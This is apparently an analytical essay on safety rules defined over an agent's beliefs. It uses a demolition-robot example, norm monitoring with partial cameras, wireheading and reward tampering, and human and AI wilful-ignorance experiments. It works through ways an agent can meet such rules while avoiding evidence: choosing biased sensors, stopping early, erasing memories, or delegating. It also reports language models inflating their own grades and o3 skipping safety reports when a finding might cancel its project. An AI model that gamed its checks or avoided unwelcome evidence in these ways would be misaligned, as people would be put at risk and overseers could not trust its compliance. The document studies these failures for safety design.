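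A robot with an accurate microphone can also go wrong by counting the same evidence more than once. If it hears silence three times and treats the readings as independent, it will put the probability that someone is inside at about 0.0006. But if the person inside is asleep, all three readings are silent for the same reason, and the second and third add no information. The probability should have stayed at 0.02, roughly thirty times higher. A stricter threshold would not have helped much, because the robot could have gotten below it by listening a few more times.

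Errors can also build up over time when a robot learns its model from data. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) study this problem in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, where learners estimate the hidden state with an inexact model. They show that the estimate remains stable under mixing conditions, which roughly mean that the effect of the past fades. This result gives less protection to a robot that relies for hours on one early observation.

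Errors about how likely things are don't affect a shield, but the 2025 paper on shields acknowledges that a shielded agent may break the safety rule if the model leaves out something that can happen. Suppose the designer's model says that nobody can enter a room after a guard has cleared it, but the room has a second door. Once the guard has finished, "occupied" drops out of the robot's belief support, and the shield permits demolition. Even if the microphone later picks up voices, the robot will put them down to error, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability of "occupied", which is zero.

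In logic, an agent can know only what is true. But if a robot's model omits a room's second door, the robot can meet the formal test for knowing that the room is empty while someone is inside. A designer can reduce this danger by having the model include events that seem far-fetched, since a shield that allows for too many possibilities is still safe. However, each added possibility can make the shield block more actions.

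A mistaken belief would be harder to find in the trained network of Christoffersen and colleagues. The network has no explicit belief state, so after an accident an investigator could not look up the probability it had assigned to someone being in the room.

### Monitors that see only some actions

Whoever enforces the rules may not see everything either. Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, describe three robots that move between six offices under a rule that no robot may enter an office occupied by another. A monitor knows where the robots start but has cameras in only some corridors.

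At the start, robot 1 is in office a, robot 2 in d and robot 3 in e. Robot 1 then moves to b while the other two move into a, which counts as occupied because robot 1 was there when they set off. The cameras show only robot 1's move, so a monitor that relied on them alone would report no violation. But on the next turn, a camera shows robot 3 leaving a. Robot 3 must therefore have entered a on the turn before, so the monitor can identify the violation. The cameras never show robot 2. But from d it could only have gone to a or e, which were both occupied, so the monitor can infer that robot 2 broke the rule without determining which office it entered.

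The monitor reports a violation only when its observations establish one. It treats a prohibition as violated if they show that a robot did the forbidden thing, and as fulfilled only if they show what every robot did and none of them did it. Otherwise, the answer is "unknown". For obligations, the conditions are reversed. The monitor can confirm that a robot did what was required, but it can establish that a robot failed to do it only if its observations show what every robot did. This makes a duty to look before demolishing harder to enforce than a ban on demolishing, because an inspector who saw only part of what happened might have missed the robot looking.

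Criado and Such simulated buildings with up to 500 offices and 250 robots. They compared a monitor that used only what the cameras showed with one that also reconstructed unseen moves.

| Corridors with cameras | Violations found from cameras alone | Violations found with reconstruction | Of these, exact move unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 23% | 9% |
| 40% | 31% | 52% | 12% |
| 60% | 55% | 81% | 10% |
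| 80% | 78% | 95% | 4% |

(The percentages above are shares of all violations.) Reconstruction helps considerably, but almost half of the violations still go unpunished when 40 percent of the corridors have cameras. The robots in these simulations chose their moves at random, and robots that had learned where the cameras were could presumably escape punishment more often.

The monitor thus follows its own belief-state rule, punishing a robot only if the monitor knows that the robot broke the norm. Some training methods avoid this limit by giving the supervisor direct access to the facts. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes one in which labels on each state the agent visits determine whether it has committed a violation. In a simulator, where the true state is available, a designer could then penalise a robot for demolishing an occupied room whether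 or not the robot knew that anyone was inside. Alcaraz also warns of "norm avoidance", in which an agent learns to game its norms and doesn't behave as its designer expected.

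## Why a rule about belief can reward not looking

An agent can get around a belief-state rule without breaking it, because the agent partly controls what it finds out. Several of the designs in the last section combine a reward for doing a task with a rule that limits what the agent may do to earn it. Suppose the demolition robot gets 10 for demolishing a room and loses 1 for looking, but its reward leaves out the 100 of harm to anyone inside. The designer relies on the rule to prevent that harm.

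Under the knowledge-triggered prohibition, a robot that doesn't look may demolish the room and gets 10. Looking takes 1 off its reward, and the robot may then demolish the room only if it is empty, which has probability 0.9. The expected reward for looking is therefore 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, which is less than 10, so the robot doesn't look. Under the knowledge-conditioned permission, the robot gets nothing unless it looks, so it looks.

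| | Without looking | Looking first |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's payoff, knowledge-triggered prohibition | 10 | 8 |
| The same, with harm counted | 0 | 8 |
| Robot's payoff, knowledge-conditioned permission | 0 | 8 |

Under the prohibition, the robot gains 2 by not looking, but the total with harm counted falls by 8. The robot would still choose not to look if looking itself subtracted nothing from its payoff, because looking brings a 0.1 chance of losing a job worth 10, an expected loss of 1. This expected loss is greatest in the rooms most likely to be occupied, which are also the rooms where looking is most likely to save someone. If the room were as likely to be occupied as empty, the robot would still get 10 without looking but only 4 if it looked.

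Pacuit and colleagues' absolute duties have a similar feature, since learning can create them but never cancel them.

### Free information for an ordinary agent

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent who maximises expected payoff never does worse, on average, by making a free observation before choosing, which seems to rule out a reward for not looking. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering a puzzle raised by A. J. Ayer. A gambler can work out a horse's chances from the name of its jockey alone, or from the jockey and many other facts. Ayer asked why the gambler should bet on the second probability if both are correct relative to their evidence.

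The proof compares choosing one act now with choosing an act after each possible result. Let P(Hᵢ) be the probability of hypothesis i, P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) the probability of result k if that hypothesis is true, and uᵢⱼ the payoff of act j if it is true. Write

f(j, k) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

for the part of act j's expected payoff that comes from cases with result k. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

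On the left, the agent can pick a different act for each result, while on the right it has to pick the same act for all of them. The agent on the left could still pick the same act every time, so the left side can't be smaller. The left side is larger unless one act is best after every result.

We can draw the same proof as a graph. Suppose the robot has no rule but counts the harm in its payoff, and let p be the probability that somebody is inside. Demolishing is worth 10 − 100p, a falling straight line, and leaving is worth 0, a flat line. The robot takes whichever is higher, so its payoff follows the falling line until p is 0.1 and the flat line after that. This curve is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on it never passes below it. Before the robot makes an observation, the beliefs it might end up with average to its current belief. Because the curve is convex,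 the average payoff at those new beliefs is at least the payoff at the current one. For example, at p = 0.1 the robot's payoff is 0 without looking. After a free look, it is 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, an average of 9.

Good had several forerunners. Ramsey proved a similar result in a two-page note, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, which lay in a Cambridge archive until 1986 and was published in 1990. Torsell also names the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who published a related argument in 1931.

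The theorem assumes that the observation costs nothing and that making it does not change the facts on which the acts depend. It also assumes that the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and has the same acts available whatever it learns. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the conclusion "clearly false" if stated without such presuppositions.

### When bad news takes away an option

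A belief-state rule violates the last of these conditions. Suppose the rule forbids demolition if the probability that someone is inside is above 0.2. At 0.1 the robot may go ahead, so it gets 10. If it takes a free look first, it finds no one inside with probability 0.9 and gets 10, but otherwise it has to leave and gets 0, so its expected payoff falls to 9. Under this rule, the robot's payoff is 10 for every belief up to 0.2 and 0 for every belief above that, and this step function is not convex. Starting from 0.1, looking can't raise the payoff above 10, but it can move the robot's belief above 0.2, where the payoff is 0.

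Sulganik and Zilcha (1996), in *The Value of Information*, studied decisions in which a signal changes what the agent may do. They explain that in the usual theory an agent can always ignore information it doesn't like, but in these decisions it can't. In their example, a manager receives a signal about the firm's prospects, and insider dealing laws then restrict the manager's trading. A manager who wants to sell shares may therefore be better off not opening the quarterly report first.

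One can defend the theorem by saying that it applies only when looking has no drawback, and that here looking takes away some of the agent's options. This is a fair description, but the rule is what takes those options away, since looking doesn't change the room or the people in it.

Sulganik and Zilcha also found a condition under which better information never hurts. One instrument is worse than another if its results could come from adding noise to the other's results. The condition is that whenever the noise can turn the better instrument's result y into the worse one's result z, every act open to the agent after z is also open after y.

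Not looking is equivalent to using the noisiest possible instrument, one that gives the same blank result whether or not anyone is inside. The knowledge-triggered prohibition fails the condition because the robot may demolish after the blank result but not after seeing people. The knowledge-conditioned permission meets the condition because it allows demolition only when the probability that someone is inside is exactly zero. The belief after a noisy result is an average of the beliefs that the sharper results behind it would have produced, and an average of probabilities is zero only if all of them are zero. So if the robot may demolish after the noisy result, it may also demolish after any of those sharper results. This argument fails if the rule instead uses a threshold between zero and one, because an average below the threshold can include probabilities above it.

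An agent may also prefer a less informative instrument even when the more informative one offers more acts after each result. In one of Sulganik and Zilcha's examples, the agent has two available acts after each signal with full information, but only one with no information. The agent still prefers no information, because with full information each useful act is available only when the agent knows it won't work.

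### A dilemma about chance constraints

Management scientists met the same difficulty in the 1970s, in problems with chance constraints, which require something to hold with at least a given probability. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example with the result

0 > EVSI > EVPI

EVSI is the expected value of sample information, such as an imperfect test, and EVPI is the expected value of perfect information. In Blau's example, both kinds of information did harm, and perfect information did more harm than sample information.

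The demolition robot can reproduce this. The table compares four free observations for a robot with a prior of 0.1. One comes from a sensor that never gives a false alarm but misses half the people. The middle column is for a robot that follows the 0.2 threshold and ignores harm, and the last column is for a robot that has no rule but counts harm in its payoff.

| Free observation | Robot with the 0.2 threshold | Robot that counts harm |
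|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| Sensor that misses half the people | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| Clear look | 9 | 9 |
| Microphone, 85 percent accurate | 7.8 | 6.3 |

For the robot with the threshold, the half-blind sensor is worth −0.5 and the clear look is worth −1, which is Blau's ordering. The microphone is even worse, because its false alarms also stop the robot from demolishing empty rooms. The robot that counts harm benefits from all three instruments, and most from the clear look.

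One response is to replace the constraint with a payoff that counts harm. Jagannathan did something like this in 1985 and found that information then no longer had negative value. LaValle objected, in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”*, that the new problem was not equivalent to the old one and so did not refute Blau. Nau returned to their exchange in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited (A Note)* and used a numerical example to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained problems.

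The robot example illustrates LaValle's point. If the harm were 50 and the robot counted it in its payoff, demolishing would be worth 10 − 50p, which is positive when p is below 0.2 and negative when p is above it. Given the same belief about a room, this robot and the one with the 0.2 threshold would therefore act the same way, apart from a tie at exactly 0.2, so an inspector who watched them only after they had formed their beliefs could not tell them apart. But at a prior of 0.1, a free look raises the first robot's payoff from 5 to 9 and lowers the second's from 10 to 9.

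Whether the rule rewards not looking also depends on when the constraint applies. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) describes planners whose safety constraint applies again at every belief the plan can reach before its end. If the designer applied the 0.2 limit only once, to the plan as a whole, the robot could look and then demolish regardless, at a total risk of 0.1, so a free look could never lower its payoff. However, the robot would also be allowed to demolish a room after seeing people in it, which few designers would accept.

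### Choosing what the sensor can miss

A robot whose prior is above the threshold can't avoid information altogether, because it needs some evidence that a room is empty before it may demolish it. But it might be able to choose the source of that evidence. Suppose the prior probability that a room is occupied is 0.3 and the threshold is still 0.2. A perfect sensor finds 70 percent of rooms empty, so the robot may demolish 70 percent of them.

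Now suppose the robot can choose a sensor with two results, "clear" and "occupied". After "occupied" it is certain that somebody is inside, and after "clear" its belief is exactly 0.2, which the rule allows. Let q be the probability of "clear". The beliefs have to average out to the prior, so

0.2q + 1 × (1 − q) = 0.3

and q = 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875. The robot may therefore demolish 87.5 percent of the rooms.

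Of 1,000 rooms, 700 are empty and 300 are occupied. The sensor reports "clear" for all 700 empty rooms and for 175 of the occupied ones, so exactly 20 percent of the 875 rooms it clears are occupied. The robot demolishes all 875 without breaking its rule. With the perfect sensor, it would have demolished only the 700 empty rooms and hurt nobody.

The method comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow 2011). In the paper's example, a prosecutor and a judge both believe before the investigation that there is a 30 percent chance the defendant is guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses the investigation but has to report its full result. An investigation that always found the truth would lead to a conviction 30 percent of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and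 for three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60 percent of the time, even though she knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, with honest updating, an investigation can produce any distribution of beliefs that averages out to the prior. If one plots the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief and stretches a string tightly over the top of the graph, the height of the string at the prior is the most the sender can achieve. For the robot, the payoff is 1 up to a belief of 0.2 and 0 above that, so the string slopes down from 1 at a belief of 0.2 to 0 at a belief of 1. At a prior of 0.3, its height is 0.875. In general, for a prior p above a threshold θ, the highest possible share of permitted demolitions is (1 − p) / (1 − θ).

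The prosecutor and the judge in the courtroom are two people with different aims, whereas in the robot the planner acts as the prosecutor when it picks the sensor, and the rule acts as the judge. The robot never deceives itself, and anyone who checked its beliefs would find them accurate.

Under the knowledge-triggered prohibition, a robot that uses only the microphone may demolish every room, because the microphone never gives it knowledge that a room is occupied.

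### Stopping, forgetting and delegating

A robot that can't choose its sensor may still be able to choose when to stop using it. Suppose the prior is again 0.3 and the threshold 0.2, and the robot can listen through the microphone as often as it likes without penalty. One silent reading lowers the belief to 0.07, so the robot may start. If it hears voices first, the belief rises to 0.71, and a silent reading after that only brings it back to 0.3. The robot may therefore start once silent readings outnumber readings of voices by one.

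If the robot listens once, it gets permission in 64 percent of rooms. If it keeps listening until it gets permission, it eventually succeeds in every empty room. In an occupied room, it succeeds with probability 0.15 / 0.85, or about 0.18, assuming the readings are independent. It therefore gets permission in 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.18, or about 75 percent of rooms. If the designer made it take several hundred readings before deciding, it would almost always know the truth and would get permission in about 70 percent. The robot thus gets permission more often by stopping at the first favourable result from a poor microphone than it would with a perfect sensor. No stopping rule can raise the figure above 87.5 percent, because the probabilities the robot assigns to a room being occupied must still average 0.3.

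Forgetting works differently because it undoes an observation the agent has already made. A robot that sees people in a room and then erases its memory no longer knows that they are there. If it erases every observation, whether or not it saw people, it returns to its prior of 0.1 and is allowed to start work under both the 0.2 threshold and the knowledge-triggered prohibition. Erasing only sightings of people is less effective if the robot's model includes this habit, because a blank memory is then evidence that somebody is inside.

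Garcia (2024), in *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, proposes agents that have part of their utility function hidden from them and lose utility if they learn what that part contains. Garcia argues that a rational agent of this kind won't even reason about the hidden part, because what it learned would permanently lower its utility. The loss is permanent only because the design also forbids the agent to delete its memories. Otherwise, it could learn what it wanted and then forget it. The design is meant to make agents behave well by leaving them to infer what their designers would approve of, but it relies on the same incentive that keeps the demolition robot from looking.

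Banning an agent from deleting its records doesn't make it read them. Good treated consulting one's own records as another observation, and under his theorem an agent should do it when it uses almost no resources. The robot with the 0.2 threshold and a prior of 0.1 has no more incentive to open an old inspection log than to open the door.

An agent can also leave the investigating or the acting to someone else. Suppose one robot inspects rooms and another demolishes them, and each follows the knowledge-triggered prohibition. The inspector finds that a room is occupied but doesn't tell the other robot, which demolishes the room without knowing. Neither breaks its rule, because the rule doesn't require the inspector to report what it saw. In Uma's case Ann had a duty to speak, but Pacuit and colleagues derived it from the assumption that everyone shares the same values. Choosing an adviser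 can have a similar effect. Sulganik and Zilcha point out that experts such as lawyers and doctors not only estimate probabilities but also shape which acts are open to their clients.

People can spend a lifetime avoiding knowledge that would give them duties. Carbonell notes that choosing to live in an economically diverse neighbourhood might teach someone about the cares of the working poor. Someone who would rather not have the resulting duties can live elsewhere, and may never have to refuse anyone help.

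### Rewards that depend on beliefs

In all these cases the agent's beliefs fit the evidence it had, but in wireheading the agent corrupts the evidence. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chess program that gets a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. A sufficiently intelligent program would realise that it could modify its sensors to report the maximum reward whatever happened on the board.

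Everitt and Hutter contrast this with an agent whose utility depends on the state of the board. It predicts how each action will affect the board, and so predicts that tampering with a sensor won't help it win. They compare tampering to entering the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers a lifetime of pleasant delusions. An agent that maximises its reward signal would enter the machine, but one that cares about the state of the world would not.

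An agent that sees only part of its surroundings has to evaluate states through its beliefs, so it matters how the reward depends on them. In the standard form, the reward for action a at belief b is the average of the rewards in the possible states, which *Belief-State Engine* writes as

r(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a)

This is linear in the belief, and an honest observation leaves the average belief unchanged. So the agent can't gain from observing unless it uses the information to act better.

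Other forms are easier to exploit. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 5 if, at the end of the day, the robot thinks there is at most a 0.1 chance that it has hurt anyone. A robot that demolishes one room without looking and never checks the rubble ends the day thinking the chance is exactly 0.1, so it is certain to collect the bonus. If it checks the rubble, it collects the bonus only with probability 0.9. The bonus, which was meant to reward care, therefore gives the robot a reason not to search for survivors.

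Bramblett and Srivastava cite Everitt and Hutter when they warn against belief-based rewards. Yet *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) recommends such rewards as a remedy for tampering. In its example, an agent collects diamonds, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in a goal area. The agent can tape pictures of diamonds over its camera lens and collect the reward without moving any diamonds. This would not work if the reward were based on the agent's beliefs, because an agent that can predict what it will see once its view clears has reason to keep track of where the real diamonds are.

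The remedy works only if the agent plans with its current model of the world and gains nothing by changing that model. The reward function also has to read the agent's beliefs correctly. If one model represents 90 percent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1) and a later model represents it as (0.1, 0.9), the same reward function would encourage the opposite behaviour. Finally, the agent's observations must sometimes reveal whether it has done the task. The paper suggests giving the reward only when it is clear that the task is complete, so that the agent has a reason to find out. The demolition robot had a reason not to find out, because it received its bonus unless something had gone wrong and it knew enough to suspect it.

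*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) models an agent whose actual reward depends on its observations, while the reward its designer intended depends on the true state. In the experiments, language models wireheaded by inflating their own grades when those grades determined their reward. Every condition used the same self-evaluation procedure, which suggests that control over the reward was a cause.

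*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, whose reward depended partly on an internal "need" they could relieve. The reward for relieving it was capped, and solving the task was optimal at every setting checked. In both tasks tried, the agents still relieved the need and left the task unsolved. A modest penalty for resetting the need signal was enough to get them to solve the task. Calculating which behaviour earns the most reward therefore doesn't always predict what a trained agent will do.

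### A goal in the world and a rule about belief

Bramblett and Srivastava address this by defining the rules in terms of the agent's beliefs and the goal in terms of the true state. Their spaceship robot can't end its costs by becoming convinced that it has reached the right repair station, so it gains nothing from this kind of wireheading.

The planner can still choose thresholds that make observations irrelevant, as it does in both low-cost regions of the spaceship problem. In one of them, the robot repairs itself only if it is at least 83 percent likely to be broken, but the threshold for repairing the ship is 10 percent or less. These thresholds comply with the rules as written, but they make the robot readier to repair the ship than itself, even though the ship is the repair the user would rather not risk.

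A goal defined on the true state also has to include everything the designer cares about. Suppose the demolition robot's goal is only that the room is down, and its rule is to demolish if Pr(occ) is at most Θ and otherwise to look. A planner that minimizes steps will set Θ at 0.1 or higher, so the robot never looks.

Adding "and nobody is hurt" to the goal may not be enough to make the robot look. Say a room is empty with probability 0.9, and looking and demolishing take one step each. The robot loses one point for each step until it reaches its goal, up to a deadline of 20 steps. If it hurts someone, it can never reach the goal, so demolishing at once loses 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 points on average. If it looks first and has to abandon occupied rooms, it loses 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8. It misses its goal in an occupied room either way, so looking only adds a step when the room is empty.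 But if it can lead people out in five steps and then demolish, looking first loses only 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 7 = 2.5, so the robot looks.

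## Whether people and AI models avoid unwelcome evidence

The demolition robot leaves the door shut because its reward doesn't count harm to anyone inside. Most people care at least a little about those they might harm, so they might behave differently. Economists have tested this with the dictator game, in which one of two players, the dictator, alone decides how much money each gets.

In an experiment in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), dictators chose between option A, which paid them $6 and the other player $1, and option B, which paid each player $5. When dictators could see all the amounts, 74 percent chose B, giving up $1 so that a stranger would get $4 more.

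Other dictators saw only their own payoffs, which were still $6 for A and $5 for B. A coin toss had determined whether the other player's amounts were the same as before or swapped. If they were swapped, A was better for both players. Dictators could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44 percent chose without clicking. The table shows how many chose fairly when the amounts had not been swapped, so that taking the extra dollar left the other player with less.

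| Dictators | Share choosing $5 each |
|---|---|
| Saw all the amounts from the start | 74% |
| Could click, and did | 75% |
| Could click, and didn't | 0% |
| Everyone who could click | 37% |

A dictator who chooses B because she wants the stranger to have the money has good reason to click and see the stranger's payoffs, since looking is free and can only help her do that. "Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room" concludes that many of the fair dictators mainly disliked appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. If so, they were following something like a prohibition triggered by knowledge. They wouldn't take the extra dollar if they knew it would cost somebody else four, but they would take it if they didn't know.

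Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested whether dictators avoided the button because clicking takes some effort and delays the payment. They replaced it with two paper folders, one with the other player's amounts and one without. Dictators had to open one of them, so finding out took no extra work. The experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. The share choosing fairly still fell from 78 percent to 22 percent, and 53 percent of dictators opened the folder without the amounts. The experiment had only 54 students, half of whom were dictators.

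*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people and found that 40 percent avoided information they could easily have had. The share of altruistic choices was about 55 percent when people were given the information and 39 percent when they could avoid it, a fall of 15.6 percentage points. The original experiment found a typical rate of ignorance, but its fall of 37 points greatly overstated the usual effect on behaviour.

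That rate varies widely between experiments, from 16 to 73 percent in 14 studies that Grossman and Hua (2025) reviewed in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*. More people look at the information when doing so is easy and they aren't under time pressure. Small changes in wording can have large effects. Some studies, including one in Norway, did not find the usual effect.

### Excuses and inattention

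People who don't click may want an excuse to take the money. They may also have overlooked the button, misunderstood the game or not bothered to think about it. An uninformed dictator has no reason to accept $5 when she could have $6, so both kinds of people choose A.

To test why people stay ignorant, Vu and her colleagues compared people who chose to learn how their decision would affect others with people who were told. Those who chose to learn picked the altruistic option seven percentage points more often. Two of the researchers argue in Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know* that this gap would not exist if people stayed ignorant only through confusion, laziness or indifference.

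The gap could arise even if no one wanted an excuse. Suppose that 55 of 100 dictators would choose fairly if told the amounts and 45 would not. Suppose also that 29 percent of each group overlook the button, or 16 fair dictators and 13 selfish ones. Another 11 selfish dictators see the button but don't click, because they would take the $6 whatever they learned. Then 40 dictators stay ignorant and 39 of the 100 choose fairly. All 39 clicked, so they make up 65 percent of the 60 who did. These figures are close to the ones in the meta-analysis, though the gap is ten points instead of seven.

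A better test removes the need for an excuse. In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, Exley and Kessler (2021) had some participants choose payments for two strangers, one of whom received the money that would normally have gone to the person choosing. These participants could not gain from either option, so they had no selfishness to hide. Between 41 and 55 percent of them still avoided the information, compared with 62 to 72 percent of participants whose own money was at stake. On these figures, a wish to protect one's image explains at most 19 to 34 percent of the avoidance in the original game.

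Much of the remaining avoidance seems to come from how the experiment presents the choice. In the usual version, participants can pick A or B immediately, and looking at the information is an extra step. When Exley and Kessler made people decide whether to look before they could pick an option, in a game without any conflict between the players, avoidance fell from about 46 percent to between 20 and 25 percent. More than 90 percent of participants who already had the information chose the option that was better for the other person, so the avoidance wasn't simply indifference to others.

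In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, Tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) followed 878 people through several such choices over ten days. When participants divided money between themselves and a charity, 23 percent chose not to find out what the charity would get. When they divided it between two charities and had to weigh fairness against the total amount given, 20 percent stayed ignorant. The figure was 13 percent when one option was better for one charity and no worse for the other.

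Because the same people made all these choices, the researchers could identify those who stayed ignorant only when their own money was at stake. This group made 41 percent of the decisions to stay ignorant in that situation. But many of them were just as selfish when they had full information, so they had little need of an excuse. Only 21 percent of the decisions came from members of this group who were generous when they knew the amounts and became selfish when they could avoid knowing. A third came from people who stayed ignorant in all three situations, which looks more like inattention.

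The estimate depends on the method. Exley and Kessler's calculation, applied to the same data, attributes only 9 percent of the ignorance to image concerns. Tho Pesch and colleagues also infer motives from patterns of choice, and participants who dropped out tended to be less generous than those who stayed. Still, both experiments suggest that a minority of the people who don't look are seeking an excuse.

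### Looking for evidence that lowers the bill

Someone who wants to owe less is likely to avoid evidence that they owe more and look for evidence that they owe less, a pattern that inattention would not explain. Spiekermann and Weiss (2016) tested this in *Objective and Subjective Compliance*. They distinguish people who apply a norm to the facts (a world-state rule) from people who apply it to their own beliefs (a belief-state rule).

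In their experiment, 48 dictators each had up to 20 euros to share with a receiver, who was equally likely to have done well or badly in a quiz. Most participants in an earlier session had said that a dictator ought to give 10 euros to a high performer and 5 to a low performer. Each dictator committed to an amount for each case. Dictators who didn't find out which kind of receiver they had would pay the average of their two amounts.

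The dictators learned only then that they could open envelopes. A silver envelope had a 50% chance of identifying a low performer but could never identify a high one. A gold envelope did the reverse. Dictators could open one of each, just one, or neither.

Suppose a dictator has committed to 10 and 5 euros. If she opens no envelopes, she pays 7.50. If she opens only a silver envelope, she has a one in four chance of learning that she owes 5 and otherwise still pays 7.50, for an average of 6.88. If she opens only a gold envelope, she pays 8.13 on average, and if she opens both, she pays 7.50 on average.

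Among the 30 dictators who had promised more to high performers, 43 percent opened only a silver envelope, three times as many as opened only a gold one. Another 30 percent opened both. Among the 17 who had promised the same amount either way, and so had nothing to gain, almost nobody opened only a silver envelope. Both envelopes take the same effort to open, so laziness can't explain the difference.

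The dictators could save money by choosing their evidence because small changes in belief didn't change the payment. If a silver envelope is empty, the probability that the receiver is a high performer rises from one half to two thirds, but the dictator still pays 7.50. If the payment rose in proportion to the probability, she would owe 8.33 after an empty envelope, and her average payment would return to 7.50. The experimenters imposed the payment rule, so the study doesn't show how common such rules are in ordinary life.

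### Offering safety evidence to AI models

In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) used a test called SAFE (Safety-Aware Fact-Seeking Evaluation) to give AI models a choice between seeking evidence first and acting immediately. In one scenario, the model plays a clinical director deciding whether to launch an AI system for emergency triage. It can ask for a clinical validation report first or launch without it.

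A successful launch earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150, and a delay or cancellation earns nothing. The prompt gives a 10, 40 or 70 percent probability that the evidence will reveal a problem. It also describes how serious such problems have been in the past, at one of four levels ranging from a mislabelled setting that affects nobody to a systematic bias against a protected group.

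A model loses 0, 10, 30 or 60 points for looking at the evidence. In an "extreme" condition, asking for the evidence triggers a mandatory review that may cancel the project. The evidence is either a report that is ready to read, a report that might exist in the records, or background material that might contain something relevant. Tafveez combined all of these with five fields of work, including healthcare and cybersecurity, which gives 5 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 900 environments. Each model went through each environment five times.

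Unlike the demolition robot's reward, these payoffs include a penalty for failure. If every problem caused a failure unless the model found it and halted the launch, looking would be worth 150 points times the probability of a problem. That is 15 points at 10 percent and 105 at 70 percent, so a model that maximised its points would give up 60 points to look at 70 percent but not at 10 percent. The prompts don't specify how often an undetected problem causes a failure, so there isn't a single correct answer, but the probability of a problem should clearly affect whether the model looks.

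The table gives the results for reports that were ready to read. GPT-5.5 and o3 are OpenAI models, and the other two are Anthropic's.

| Model | Inspected overall | From negligible to high severity | From 10% to 70% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 85% to almost 100% | Close to 100% throughout |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 51% to 98% | 60% to 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 39% to almost 100% | 60% to 74% |
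| o3 | 48% | 15% to 89% | 40% to 53% |

Severity had a much larger effect than probability, perhaps partly because the highest severity level introduced discrimination and legal trouble as well as a bigger problem. Every model except Opus, which nearly always looked, inspected the evidence less often as the price of looking rose. When Tafveez made looking free in cases where a model had skipped the evidence, the model changed its answer 91 to 100 percent of the time. Raising the probability to 70 percent instead changed between 9 and 30 percent of such answers for three of the models, and 66 percent for Opus.

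When models read the report and found a problem serious enough to call for a halt, they halted the launch in 88 to 100 percent of cases. But o3 skipped the report more than half the time, so a test that began by telling models about the problem would have made o3 look much safer than it was.

### A duty to fix the problem and a threat to the reward

A model might skip the evidence because finding a problem would oblige it to fix it, or because it could then lose the 100 points. Tafveez separated these two reasons in a further test with 50 scenarios, all using the unspecified background material. The model lost either 60 points or nothing for looking. Some prompts told the model it could use what it found however it liked. Others required it to address any problem before launch, and some of these added that doing so "may delay or cancel the project."

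When looking was free and there was no duty, all four models looked every time. The table shows the cases in which mentioning a duty made a clear difference.

| | No duty | Duty to fix problems | Duty to fix problems, with possible delay or cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, looking is free | 100% | 86% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, looking is free | 100% | 96% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5, looking costs 60 | 33% | 47% | 55% |
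| Claude Opus 4.8, looking costs 60 | 72% | 92% | 96% |

For o3, the duty alone lowered inspection by 14 percentage points, and the warning about delay or cancellation lowered it by another 46. Sonnet showed the same pattern on a much smaller scale. GPT-5.5 and Opus inspected every time when inspection was free, even with the warning. Charging 60 points to inspect had a larger effect than the duty on most models. Without the duty, the charge cut inspection from 100 percent to 33 percent for GPT-5.5, 18 percent for o3, 72 percent for Opus and 32 percent for Sonnet.

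Tafveez concludes that the models were generally not avoiding evidence because they would have to fix what they found, and that this weakens the case for strategic ignorance. That is reasonable for an aversion to duties as such, but an agent without that aversion can still have a reason not to look. The demolition robot has no such aversion but could lose a job by looking, and the warning about cancellation gives the models the same incentive. If a minor fault probably wouldn't cause a failure, a model can expect more points from launching without finding it. o3's fall from 100 to 40 percent, with the information freely available, is what one would expect from an agent responding to that incentive.

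The test also doesn't completely separate the duty from the threat. The prompts without the warning don't guarantee that the project will go ahead, and a model may infer that fixing a problem takes time. In the main experiment's medium-severity scenarios, for example, the prompt mentions two to three weeks of engineering work. Some of o3's 14-point drop could still be a response to the threat.

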